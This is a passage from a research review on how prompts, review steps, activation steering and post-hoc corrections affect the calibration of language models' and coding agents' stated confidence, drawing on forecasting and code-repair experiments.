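Someone with records of past successes and failures could therefore get much of the benefit more easily. Kaddour and colleagues tried Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated confidence into observed success rates. It lowered the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01. With an AUROC of 0.58, the fitted curve probably moves most estimates close to 35%, so the low ECE is less impressive than it sounds. Still, GPT's bug-hunting review was no better calibrated than its ordinary review after this simple correction.

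### The instruction or the extra steps?

The bug-hunting review took 23.4 steps on average and cost $0.52 per task, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for the ordinary review. Kaddour and colleagues did not give the ordinary reviewer the same number of steps, so they can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the extra work.

In the OpenLibrary case, the extra work clearly mattered, because the flaw was in a function that the patch didn't touch. The instruction may have led the reviewer to look there. GPT's uniform drop may come from the wording alone, as with Mei and colleagues' request to identify flaws. It could also come from the reviewer finding minor flaws in good and bad patches alike.

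Extra effort alone seems unlikely to make agents well calibrated. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, more steps often went with more overconfidence, though those agents were solving the task, not reviewing a solution. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge the finished work of newer agents, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their method was better calibrated than asking directly for confidence, even when they raised the reasoning effort for the direct request to make the costs comparable.

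King and colleagues also prompted the judge to break "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims and assess those. This barely improved calibration. With Qwen3.8 27B as the judge, ECE stayed at 0.18 on software tasks, and fell from 0.49 to 0.46 on business tasks and from 0.41 to 0.38 on tasks that require specialized skills.

The full method scores each claim in a separate request and multiplies the results, which cut ECE to 0.09, 0.13 and 0.11. Multiplication by itself lowers confidence, because five claims at 90% each give 59%. On the software tasks, AUROC fell from 0.66 with the claim-by-claim prompt to 0.57 with the full method, and it hardly changed on the other two. The calibration gain therefore seems to come mostly from lower estimates rather than better recognition of failures.

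In Kaddour and colleagues' results, a similar shortcut, taking the lower of the estimates made before and after the work, gave GPT an ECE of 0.32, almost as good as the bug-hunting review's 0.30. It was less effective for Claude, with an ECE of 0.31 against the review's 0.24.

### Whether reviewing leads to better code

The bug-hunting reviewer could not edit the patches, so it could not raise the success rate. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead let an agent revise its own work. They tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. After submitting a patch, the agent audited it up to three times under a prompt calling for "genuinely hostile scrutiny", and it could run tests and change the code. With audits, the agent solved 184 problems, compared with 189 for a single attempt without them,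 and used more than four times as many steps. Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code.

Review did not help a stronger model solve more problems. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 solved 33 of 44 selected problems with its first patch, 32 after an ordinary review and 33 after a review guided by written checking procedures.

The audits may have failed partly because the Qwen model wrote weak tests. Mohsin and colleagues found that its median test contained no assertions, the statements that specify what a result should be, so it could not catch a wrong result.

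Results were better with a program that ran the agent's demonstration of the bug twice, once with the patch and once without it. A patch earned full credit only if the demonstration failed without it and passed with it. Using this check to guide several attempts solved 52.8% of the problems. Making eight ordinary attempts and choosing among them solved 46.8% and took twice as many steps. Without the run on the unpatched code, the guided search solved 47.4%. The program made the agent gather evidence that could count against its patch, which a general instruction to be critical doesn't guarantee.

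Even an instruction to gather such evidence can fail if the agent has no clear permission to act on it. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Given only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 65.0% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 60.5%. When the prompt told them to reproduce the bug first, the figures were 65.5% and 47.5%. When it also told them to make no change if there was nothing to fix, the figures rose to 80.5% and 88.5%.

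This last prompt did not noticeably affect how many real bugs the agents fixed, but they did worse when an earlier patch had fixed a bug only partly or incorrectly. In those cases, the rate at which agents wrongly left the code alone rose from 71% to 81% for Sonnet and from about 77% to 94% for GPT-5.4 mini. The prompt made the agents less willing to edit code, whether or not it needed editing.

### A clause about conflicting evidence

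Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, tested a more general instruction. They added a clause to the system prompt asking the agent to consider whether the evidence could support a different conclusion, to name "what disagrees with what", and to mention any remaining uncertainty in its final answer. The agent still had to give an answer. They drew on the same experiments asking people to consider the opposite that inspired several of the earlier prompts.

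They tested the clause on GAIA, MoNaCo and BrowseComp, three sets of questions that require searching and many steps. For each model, they selected conflict questions, on which the model had given a wrong answer without tools and then stood by it. An agent searching for the correct answer should therefore come across evidence against its own belief. Other questions from the same sets served as controls.

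Sun and colleagues define epistemic humility as a willingness to recognize, act on and communicate uncertainty. They measured it with three scores:

- Identify measures whether the agent recognized a specific conflict or missing fact before its final message. It penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms on control questions.
- Solve is the share of runs with a recognized gap in which the agent then made another tool call, never repeated a call exactly, and finished with an answer. The answer doesn't have to be right.
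- Escalate covers only wrong answers to conflict questions:

$$\text{Escalate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers whose final message names a specific conflict}}{\text{all wrong answers to conflict questions}}$$

A general remark such as "I'm not certain" doesn't count toward Escalate. GPT-5 was the judge for both Identify and Escalate. On a deliberately difficult sample, its judgments matched the majority of three human annotators 70% of the time for Identify and 72% for Escalate.

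The clause had its clearest effect on Escalate scores. On MoNaCo, GPT-5's score rose from 1.6% to 60.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 13.9% to 60.8%, and the smaller Qwen3.5 model's from 16.7% to 44.9%. On BrowseComp, GPT-5's score rose by 28 points to 30.8%, but Claude's rose only from 0% to 3.9%. Without the clause, Claude had an Identify score of 90% on BrowseComp but did not mention a conflict in any of its wrong final answers.

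The figures for Nemotron, a small model from Nvidia, look unreliable. On both GAIA and MoNaCo, its Escalate score is the same to one decimal place with and without the clause, although its accuracy on MoNaCo changed greatly. The scores may have been copied from one table to the other.

The next table shows accuracy (%) on the conflict questions without the clause, then with it.

| Model | GAIA | MoNaCo | BrowseComp |
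|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 8B | 16.1 / 17.2 | 30.2 / 11.1 | 8.3 / 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.8 / 63.6 | 8.3 / 3.7 | 55.2 / 56.0 |
| GPT-5 | 51.0 / 53.1 | 30.1 / 23.2 | 29.4 / 23.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.6 / 63.6 | 26.9 / 25.9 | 14.0 / 11.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 53.8 / 76.9 | 34.1 / 18.3 | 6.7 / 15.6 |

Accuracy fell for all five models on MoNaCo, where each had between 115 and 405 conflict questions. The other results are mixed and are often based on few questions. Claude's 18-point drop on GAIA, for example, is the difference between 9 and 7 correct answers out of 11. Sun and colleagues did not test whether the differences between the two prompts were statistically significant.

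On MoNaCo, GPT-5's accuracy also fell on the control questions, which had no known conflict. It dropped from 50.2% to 37.3%, more than on the conflict questions. The paper doesn't establish why. The agents may have abandoned correct answers, or their longer, more qualified answers may have been harder to score.

### Naming a conflict and settling it

In an example from Sun and colleagues, an agent remembers a figure of 78.4% but finds a source that gives 71.2%. Reporting both numbers warns the user, but to answer the question the agent still has to work out which is right, perhaps by checking whether they refer to the same year. The clause is an instruction to report the disagreement, with no guidance on how to settle it. On MoNaCo, Claude's Solve score rose from 37.8% to 57.3% with the clause, which means it followed up more of the gaps it recognized, but its accuracy fell.

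A higher Escalate score also doesn't mean that the warnings are well targeted. The score excludes right answers, so an agent that named a conflict in every final message would score 100%. The clause also instructs agents to do almost exactly what the judge looks for. The large gains therefore show that the agents can follow the instruction, but not that a warning helps a user tell wrong answers from right ones. Even with the clause, GPT-5's Identify score on MoNaCo was only 3.7%. Perhaps the judge couldn't see the model's reasoning, or the model came up with many of the conflicts only when writing its answer.

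Both the bug-hunting instruction and the clause changed agents' reports more reliably than their accuracy. The bug-hunting review improved calibration for all three models but did not change the patches. With the clause, agents gave many more warnings on MoNaCo, and accuracy was also lower. These reports can still be useful if someone acts on them, especially when they name a specific flaw. A programmer who reads that `get_doc` omits the new field can check that function before accepting the patch, whereas an estimate of 25% does not show where to look.

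## Whether a prefix changes the model's own uncertainty or only its wording

Many instructions in the earlier experiments changed stated confidence more than they changed answers. When a prefix lowers stated confidence from 95% to 75%, it may have lowered the model's own estimate of its chance of being right. Or it may have left that estimate the same and changed only the words or number that express it.

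A prefix that changes the model's own uncertainty should also change signals that don't depend on wording, such as how often the model repeats its answer when asked again, the probability it assigns to the answer's tokens, and its activations (the numbers a network computes internally for each token). If the prefix changes only the wording, stated confidence should change while those signals stay the same.

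A prefix can be useful even if it changes only the model's wording. A model that reports 100% confidence in nearly every answer may have internal information about its errors that these numbers don't convey. A prefix that makes it use more of the scale could lead it to express some of that information, which would improve discrimination between correct and incorrect answers.

### Comparing a model's wording with its consistency

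*MetaFaith*, released in May 2025 and published at the EMNLP conference, tests whether prompts can make a model's wording match its uncertainty. The researchers split each response into separate claims, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rates how decisively the response words each claim, from 0 to 1. They then sample 20 more responses to the same question and use the share that supports a claim as the model's internal confidence in it. For a response with *N* claims, faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between the two:

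$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\mathrm{decisiveness}_n - \mathrm{confidence}_n\bigr|$$

Their example is "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which contains two claims. Suppose Gemini rates the decisiveness of the first claim as 1.0 and that of the second as 0.5, because of "possibly". If all 20 extra responses support the first claim and 18 of them (0.9) support the second, the gaps are 0 and 0.4, and faithfulness is 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8. The response loses points because "possibly" expresses more doubt than the model's consistency warrants.

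To score a whole dataset, the researchers average faithfulness over ten levels of internal confidence, weighting each level equally. If a model's confidence covers the full range, it scores about 0.5 when it always sounds certain. It would score 0.75 if it worded every claim as a toss-up, because its wording would differ from its confidence by 0.25 on average.

The 16 models in the first experiment averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 when given no instruction about uncertainty. The researchers then tried four simple requests, such as one to "convey this uncertainty linguistically by precisely hedging this answer". Even with the best request for each dataset, the averages only reached 0.50 to 0.62, and no single wording was best for all models.

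### System prompts that ask for reflection

To improve on these requests, the researchers had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write longer system prompts. A master prompt specified which of three strategies to use, and each of the two models wrote ten prompts per strategy. The first strategy asks the answering model to reflect on its own thinking before it responds. The second describes the answering model as an agent that is very good at sensing how likely it is to be right. The third adds examples of uncertain language to that description. The simple request for hedging remained in the user's message.

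The third strategy worked best in early tests, so the researchers used it in the main experiment, on 14 models and 10 datasets. Faithfulness rose by as much as 61%. The largest gains in a model's average score were 0.30 over no instruction and 0.24 over the simple request. Human raters preferred the new responses to those from the simple request 83% of the time. Accuracy stayed about the same as with the simple request, so the prompts mostly changed how models expressed their answers.

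The researchers also tested parts of the prompt separately on PopQA. The table shows faithfulness scores for the prompts that GPT-4o wrote.

| Model | Simple request | Examples of hedging | Description of self-awareness | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

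Examples of hedging language alone produced between about half and five sixths of the gain from combining them with a description of self-awareness, so much of the improvement may come from giving the models a wider range of phrases. The description alone worked slightly better than the examples alone, but this doesn't show that the models examined their own uncertainty, because the description may just have led them to hedge more often.

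The highest score in the table, 0.75, is also what a model could get by wording every claim as equally likely to be true or false. Such blanket hedging is unlikely, because human raters preferred the new responses and would probably not favor ones that hedged everything. A correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence would be a better check. The researchers calculated one for the simpler prompts, using averages for each dataset, and it was statistically significant for only 2 of 16 models. They evaluated the reflective prompts by faithfulness and accuracy.

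### How better calibration can make wording less faithful

The researchers also combined the simple request with three methods that aim to match confidence to accuracy. Across four models and four datasets, faithfulness was between 0.51 and 0.62 with the request alone. Adding Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) prompting reduced it to between 0.17 and 0.29. Adding SAR, which estimates uncertainty from the most relevant words in an answer, reduced it to between 0.10 and 0.17. Temperature scaling improved it in 8 of the 16 model-dataset combinations and reduced it in 5.

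A method can improve factual calibration and harm faithful calibration because the first compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy, while the second compares it with the model's consistency. Suppose a model gives the same birth year in 95% of its responses and sounds 95% sure, but is right on only 40% of such questions. Its wording matches its consistency but overstates its accuracy by 55 points. If a prompt makes it sound 40% sure, the overconfidence disappears, but the wording is now 55 points below the model's consistency. The second response is more useful to someone deciding whether to believe the birth year. The two targets agree only when a model's consistency matches its accuracy.

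However, part of the decline may come from a change in measurement. SAR and temperature scaling adjust the estimate of a model's confidence, not its answer, so they can affect faithfulness only by changing the estimate that the wording is compared with. When the researchers estimated confidence with P(True) instead of the 20 extra responses, PopQA scores with the simple request fell from 0.52–0.59 to 0.07–0.41. FaR does change the prompt, but the change in measurement may also partly explain its low scores.

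### Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks

If a prefix can change stated confidence without changing the model's own uncertainty, irrelevant remarks might too. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models answered questions from eight classification tasks and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared these ratings with the token probability of the chosen option.

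In three conditions, the task followed criticism ("That's total crap"), praise ("You are a genius") or an irrelevant remark ("Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy"). In a fourth, the prompt instructed the model to make its stated confidence reflect the probabilities from its final layer. The table gives the correlation between stated confidence and token probability across questions, averaged over models and tasks.

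| Added text | Mean stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to report internal probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

All three kinds of remark raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token probability, and all six changes were statistically significant. Confidence rose by only 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, while the correlation fell by a third to a half. The instruction to report internal probabilities had no significant effect on either measure. The researchers don't explain why that instruction failed, but a model may have no way to read those probabilities and write them down.

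Critical remarks had nearly the same effect on the models' confidence as nonsense about a toaster, although criticism should have lowered it if the models had responded to the meaning of the remarks. Some of the effect therefore probably comes from placing any extra text before the question, so a fair test of a verification prefix would compare it with both an irrelevant prefix and no prefix.

The correlations could have weakened even if the models still had access to their own uncertainty, because ratings that were already above 8 moved closer to the top of the scale, leaving less room for differences between questions. In a larger comparison of 30 models, Zhang and colleagues found that more varied confidence ratings were associated with stronger correlations. Even without added remarks, the average correlation in that comparison was only 0.135.

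Prompts can also affect the internal signal. Removing the request for confidence raised the average token probability in base models, which have had no instruction training, from 57% to 62% under one of the two prompts tested, but accuracy didn't change. Instruction-trained models, which are closer to what most people use, showed no significant change.

### Where the model stores its confidence

A model's stated confidence may draw on internal signals other than token probability. To identify those signals, researchers can change the model's activations and see whether its confidence rating changes. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

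A language model works through text from left to right, so at the line break it has processed the answer but not the request for confidence. If the activations there already encode its confidence, the model must have evaluated the answer before it processed the request.

The researchers calculated the difference in activations between answers Gemma rates with high confidence and those it rates with low confidence. Adding this difference at the line break raised Gemma's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered that confidence. Making the same changes one token later had no effect. When the researchers copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, Gemma's stated confidence fell even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same.

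In a third test, they blocked direct access to the question and answer from the position where Gemma produces its rating. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control condition. With a shorter prompt, blocking that position's access to the line break changed about 21%. The researchers conclude that Gemma assesses an answer as it writes it, stores the result just after the answer, and retrieves it when prompted for its confidence.

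This information is also present outside the line break. When the researchers scrambled the answer and restored only the original line-break activations, Gemma recovered about a quarter of its lost confidence. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, disabling the line break alone had no effect, apparently because the reasoning text contained the same information.

Stated confidence reflects more than token probability. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, and the line-break activations explained a further 38%. Those activations seem to contain some assessment of how well the answer fits the question. The assessment is far from perfect, since Gemma's ratings had an AUROC of 0.71.

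A prefix before the question can influence both the answer and the stored confidence. Because the model processes text from left to right, an instruction that comes after the answer can't change activations the model has already computed. It can only affect how the model retrieves its confidence or lead it to assess the answer again.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models store good information about their accuracy, but their stated confidences are poorly calibrated because they don't use it. They tested versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

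Each model answered the same questions 50 times, and a linear probe was then trained to predict how often the model would be right. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, and its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. For Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, although the prompt never mentioned confidence and the activations were recorded before the model began its answer.

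A second probe predicted the confidence that the model stated when asked only for a rating. The researchers measured the cosine between the two probes' directions, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen2.5 7B, the cosine was below 0.04 at every layer, so moving the activations along the stated-confidence direction would hardly change the first probe's prediction of accuracy.

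Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also usually almost perpendicular, so that number shows that the directions are largely unrelated but not that the model actively separates them. In a stronger test, removing the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence left the accuracy probe with between 72% and 96% of its explanatory power.

The relationship also depends on the prompt. Using a different method, Miao and Ungar compared average activations for high and low confidence with those for high and low accuracy. The cosine similarity reached 0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also asked the model to solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination".

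However, their combined prompt asks for the rating first, and the activations come from the end of the prompt. The model hasn't written any reasoning by then, so the written solution can't have caused the reversal. The result suggests that adding a task to a prompt can change how information about accuracy relates to information about confidence inside a model, and a verification prefix could possibly do the same.

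The finding that accuracy and stated confidence are largely separate is compatible with the DeepMind result that a model's stored confidence includes an assessment of its answer. That assessment can differ from the answer's accuracy, for example if it reflects how familiar or fitting the answer seems.

### Circuits that raise stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that make it state high confidence in wrong answers. They studied Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, then rated its confidence from 0 to 99 in reply to a second message.

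For each wrong answer, the researchers replaced the model's reply with the correct one and selected the cases where this sharply lowered confidence. They then traced the original high rating to specific components and connections. In Qwen, the 3,000 most important of about 528,000 connections reproduced at least 70% of the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. Removing the top 3,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of that preference in the two models. Most of the important components were in the middle and later layers, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions.

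These circuits, or groups of connected components, seem to respond to whether an answer is the one the model chose, not whether it is true. Asked about Henry Feilden's occupation, for example, the model had said "architect". The researchers replaced wrong answers like this one with the correct answer ("politician"), another plausible but wrong answer ("priest") and an unrelated phrase ("board game"). On average, Qwen's preference for high confidence fell by about the same amount with each replacement. Similarly, models in the ownership experiments gave more confidence to answers presented as their own.

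### Steering activations compared with cautious prompts

Activation steering can adjust stated confidence without any instruction by changing the model's activations as it runs. Miao and Ungar built their steering vector using 10 notes added to the prompt, ranging from very cautious to confident, plus a prompt without a note. Some of the notes repeat the SteerConf prompts almost word for word. The vector is the average difference in activations between cases where the model stated more than 75% confidence and cases where it stated less than 25%. Cautious prompts and steering may therefore act on the same internal direction, at least when the model only rates its confidence.

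Steering has the advantage that its strength can vary by question. The researchers used the accuracy probe to predict how likely a model was to solve a problem, then chose the steering strength that would make the model state that probability as its confidence. They compared this with the full five-prompt SteerConf method. The table gives ECE (× 100) on competition math problems.

| Model | Ordinary stated confidence | SteerConf | Steering |
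|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 |

Steering cut ECE to between a third and a tenth of its original value. SteerConf reduced ECE less in two models and made it much worse in Llama. But the comparison favors steering, because steering uses the model's activations and a probe trained on questions with known answers. The models in the table also appear to be base versions, which are less likely to follow a request for caution.

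Steering may not be necessary to get these results. The probe estimates the chance of a right answer before steering begins, and steering only makes the model write that number, so someone with access to the probe could read the estimate directly. The experiment is better evidence that the information exists inside the model than that steering is a practical way to obtain it.

Zhao and colleagues steered the ten most important components of their circuits, using the same strength for every question. On PopQA, expected calibration error, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. Accuracy couldn't change because the models had already answered.

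Raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered Llama's ECE further, from 0.063 to 0.020, but worsened its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Since the answers were the same, Llama's confidence ratings probably lost some resolution, meaning they separated correct answers from incorrect ones less well. This would happen if the ratings became more alike. A prefix that asks for caution on every question could have the same effect.

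Platt scaling, a simple correction applied after the fact, reduced ECE even more than steering did, to 0.008 for Llama on PopQA. For Qwen on another set of factual questions, it reached an ECE of 0.016, compared with 0.103 for the best steering result. The researchers present steering mainly as evidence that they found the right circuits, and they did not compare it with cautious prompts.

Miao and Ungar found that steering the model's stated confidence while it was also solving the problem lowered accuracy, and stronger steering lowered it further. They therefore steer only in a separate request for confidence. A cautious prefix usually applies to the whole response, including the solution, but this result doesn't show that a prefix would also lower accuracy.

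### What a direct test would require

None of these experiments traced the effect of a verification prefix through a network, so how a prefix works is not established. Kumaran and colleagues say they did not test framing instructions, such as telling a model to respond "uncertainly" or "confidently". Such an instruction might change the confidence stored after the answer, or it might act only later, when the model turns that stored confidence into a rating.

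Their method of swapping activations could help settle the question. Researchers could run the same questions with and without a prefix, then copy the line-break activations from the plain run into the prefixed run. If stated confidence returned to its level in the plain run, the prefix would have acted through the stored assessment. If it stayed low, the prefix would more likely have acted on the final wording, although confidence information stored elsewhere could also keep it low. The comparison should include only questions on which the model gives the same answer in both runs, because a different answer would have its own assessment.

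## Comparisons of many prompts across models and datasets

Most of the experiments so far tested a few instructions on a few models. Larger comparisons vary the prompt, the model and sometimes the questions together, which shows how well a result from one combination holds for others. In the comparison with the most prompts, hardly any instruction made a reliable difference.

### Thirty-eight prompts for forecasting

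Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The 100 yes-or-no questions came from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, such as whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of 2024. The outcomes became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended.

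The control prompt asked only for a probability between 0% and 100%. The other 37 prompts added an instruction or reworded the request. The model states the probability that the event will happen, rather than an answer and a separate confidence, so a forecast further from 50% is more confident. The researchers used the Brier score and reported neither ECE nor AUROC. The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by forecasting 50% every time.

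The table shows the prompts closest to verification, caution and multiple perspectives, along with a few others for comparison. A negative change in the Brier score means an improvement over the control.

| Prompt | What it asks for | Average distance from 50% (points) | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A probability only | 13.4 | – |
| Self-Critique | Review the response for errors and correct them | 16.5 | −0.004 |
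| Metacognition | Consider whether anything was overlooked | 14.9 | −0.005 |
| Anti-Biasing (Overconfidence) | Be cautious of overconfidence | 13.7 | 0.000 |
| Explicit Uncertainty Sources | List missing information, possible flaws and surprises | 14.2 | −0.005 |
| Pros & Cons | List reasons for and against | 15.2 | −0.009 |
| Premortem | Explain how the event happened, then how it failed to | 15.4 | −0.008 |
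| Simulated Debate | Write a three-turn debate and analyze it | 13.9 | −0.003 |
| Propose-Evaluate-Select | Write five candidate answers and choose the best | 17.5 | +0.033 |
| Chain of Thought | Reason step by step | 17.2 | −0.011 |
| Base Rate First | Start from how often similar events happen | 15.9 | −0.011 |
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | Say how many of 100 similar cases would occur | 15.2 | −0.014 |
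| Bayesian Reasoning | Start from a prior probability and update it | 19.9 | +0.030 |
| Echo | Repeat the question | 13.8 | −0.006 |

None of the 37 prompts produced significantly better forecasts than the control in the main analysis, which corrected for the number of prompts. Two prompts, Bayesian Reasoning and Propose-Evaluate-Select, produced significantly worse forecasts. Self-Critique and Metacognition improved the score by slightly less than Echo, which doesn't ask the model to check anything.

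The experiment could have missed small benefits. The reported statistics imply a standard error of about 0.0055 for each prompt, so the 95% interval for Self-Critique runs from roughly −0.015 to +0.007. All the comparisons also use the same control forecasts, so if those happened to be unusually poor, every prompt would look better than it was.

The warning about overconfidence hardly changed the forecasts, and there may have been little overconfidence to correct. If each forecast *p* matches the true probability of its event, the expected Brier score is

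$$E[\mathrm{BS}] = E[p(1-p)] = 0.25 - E[(p-0.5)^2]$$

Given their mean and spread, the control prompt's forecasts would have an expected score of 0.214 if they were perfectly calibrated. Their actual score, calculated from the averages in the paper, was about 0.221, so they were already close to calibrated overall.

Two prompts made forecasts bolder by about the same amount, but the same calculation shows that they differed in calibration. Chain-of-thought forecasts would have scored 0.197 if perfectly calibrated and scored about 0.205, so most of their extra confidence was justified. Propose-Evaluate-Select forecasts would have scored 0.199 if perfectly calibrated but scored about 0.249, no better than forecasting 50% every time.

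Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty proposing and evaluating competing predictions at the same time. Another possible cause is that the prompt asks for a single candidate, whereas combining several forecasts usually works better. For Bayesian Reasoning, they suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the calculation. A model might also treat overlapping pieces of evidence as independent, which would push its forecast too far from 50%.

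### How much base rates helped

The evidence that base rates help comes from a simpler, secondary analysis, in which Frequency-Based Reasoning improved the Brier score by 0.019 and Base Rate First by 0.016. Both improvements remained significant after correction, as did the improvement from Step-Back, which asks for a general principle first. But this analysis treats the four models' forecasts on the same question as independent, which exaggerates the amount of evidence. Its estimates for nearly every prompt are also about 0.005 better than those in the main analysis, a difference as large as the estimated effect of Self-Critique.

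Correcting for multiple comparisons matters with so many prompts. If 37 prompts had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be an 85% chance that at least one would appear significant at the 5% level. Schoenegger and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. They seem to have applied it twice in the main analysis, because the values they list as uncorrected already match corrected ones. For Frequency-Based Reasoning, the p-value should be about 0.010 before correction and 0.128 after, but the paper lists 0.128 as uncorrected and 0.774 as corrected. Correcting only once would not change the conclusion.

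Surveys of people who build forecasting bots also give mixed evidence on the value of base rates. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a summary by the forecasting platform Metaculus of its own research, reports that among prize winners in the fall 2025 tournament, those who calculated base rates rigorously tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.38). In the spring 2026 survey, *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, the correlation across 41 bots was 0.02.

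### Compound prompts and reasoning models

Schoenegger and colleagues then tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions, adding OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini to the original four. Ten of the prompts combined instructions that had looked promising in the first study. The other eight came from automatic prompt generators and published forecasting research.

Again, no prompt was significantly better than the control. The best one, which combined base rates, frequencies, pros and cons, and imagined outcomes, improved the Brier score by 0.009. Base Rate First and Chain of Thought had each improved the score by 0.011, but combining them left it unchanged. This makes the original gains less convincing, especially since the researchers chose which prompts to combine partly based on their success on these same 100 questions.

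One prompt from the literature closely resembles a full verification routine. It asks the model for reasons the answer might be no, reasons it might be yes, an initial probability, and then a check on whether that probability is over- or underconfident. Its Brier score was 0.004 worse than the control's, a difference well within the range of chance.

Only one prompt had a significant effect, and it worsened the score by 0.023. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, wrote this prompt, which asked for odds on the event and then for new odds if various related statements were true. The average forecast was 50.0% with this prompt and 38.4% with one that combined two base-rate instructions, so wording could shift forecasts considerably without making them more accurate.

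The researchers describe the results for reasoning models as largely the same as for the others.

### An automated search for better prompts

In 2025 Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, used a program to search for better forecasting prompts. The program chose prompts using 112 training questions, and he tested the top two on 230 others. The best prompts for GPT-4.1 relied heavily on "red/blue teaming", in which one side attacks a forecast and the other defends it.

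The test did not score forecasts against what happened. It measured how closely they agreed with the Metaculus community's prediction, using the platform's logarithmic score. If the community gives an event probability *c* and the model gives it probability *p*, the expected score is

$$S = 100\,\bigl[c\,(1+\log_2 p) + (1-c)\,(1+\log_2(1-p))\bigr]$$

A forecast of 50% always scores 0. If the community forecast is 80%, a model scores 27.8 for forecasting 80% and 7.6 for forecasting 95%, whether or not the event happens. A model that matched the community forecast on every test question would have scored 38.8.

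The table shows the results with 90% intervals.

| Model | Control prompt | Top prompt in training | Second prompt in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | −6.4 ± 8.0 | 0.4 ± 7.1 | 11.7 ± 4.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 ± 6.3 | 21.5 ± 4.0 | 19.7 ± 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 ± 3.9 | 16.3 ± 6.6 | 18.1 ± 3.5 |

Wilson tested the prompts that worked best for GPT-4.1 on other models. They helped GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini but not DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Sonnet 4, and the weakest model gained the most. He ran each prompt only once per question, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

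The control prompt already asked for one scenario in which the event happens and another in which it doesn't, so any benefit from the red and blue teams is in addition to any from considering both outcomes. But the optimized prompts were long and differed from the control in other ways, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the opposing teams.

The gain did not carry over to real tournaments. In fall 2025, a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimized prompt averaged 2.76 points per question over about 350 questions, while its baseline averaged 4.71. Metaculus offers several untested explanations, including outdated community predictions and unrepresentative training questions. The prompt may also have become better at reproducing the community's opinion than at predicting events. In the spring 2026 survey, bots that used self-critique or red-teaming scored no better than others (correlation −0.07).

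Some of Metaculus's other findings agree with the 38-prompt study. Prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles performed significantly worse in both of its automated searches, though the samples were small. Combining several personalities produced little or no improvement in two informal tests.

Platt scaling, a simple correction fitted to past forecasts and applied to the bots' answers afterwards, improved their Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. That is a larger improvement than the best of the 37 prompts achieved in Schoenegger and colleagues' main analysis, although the bots and questions were different.

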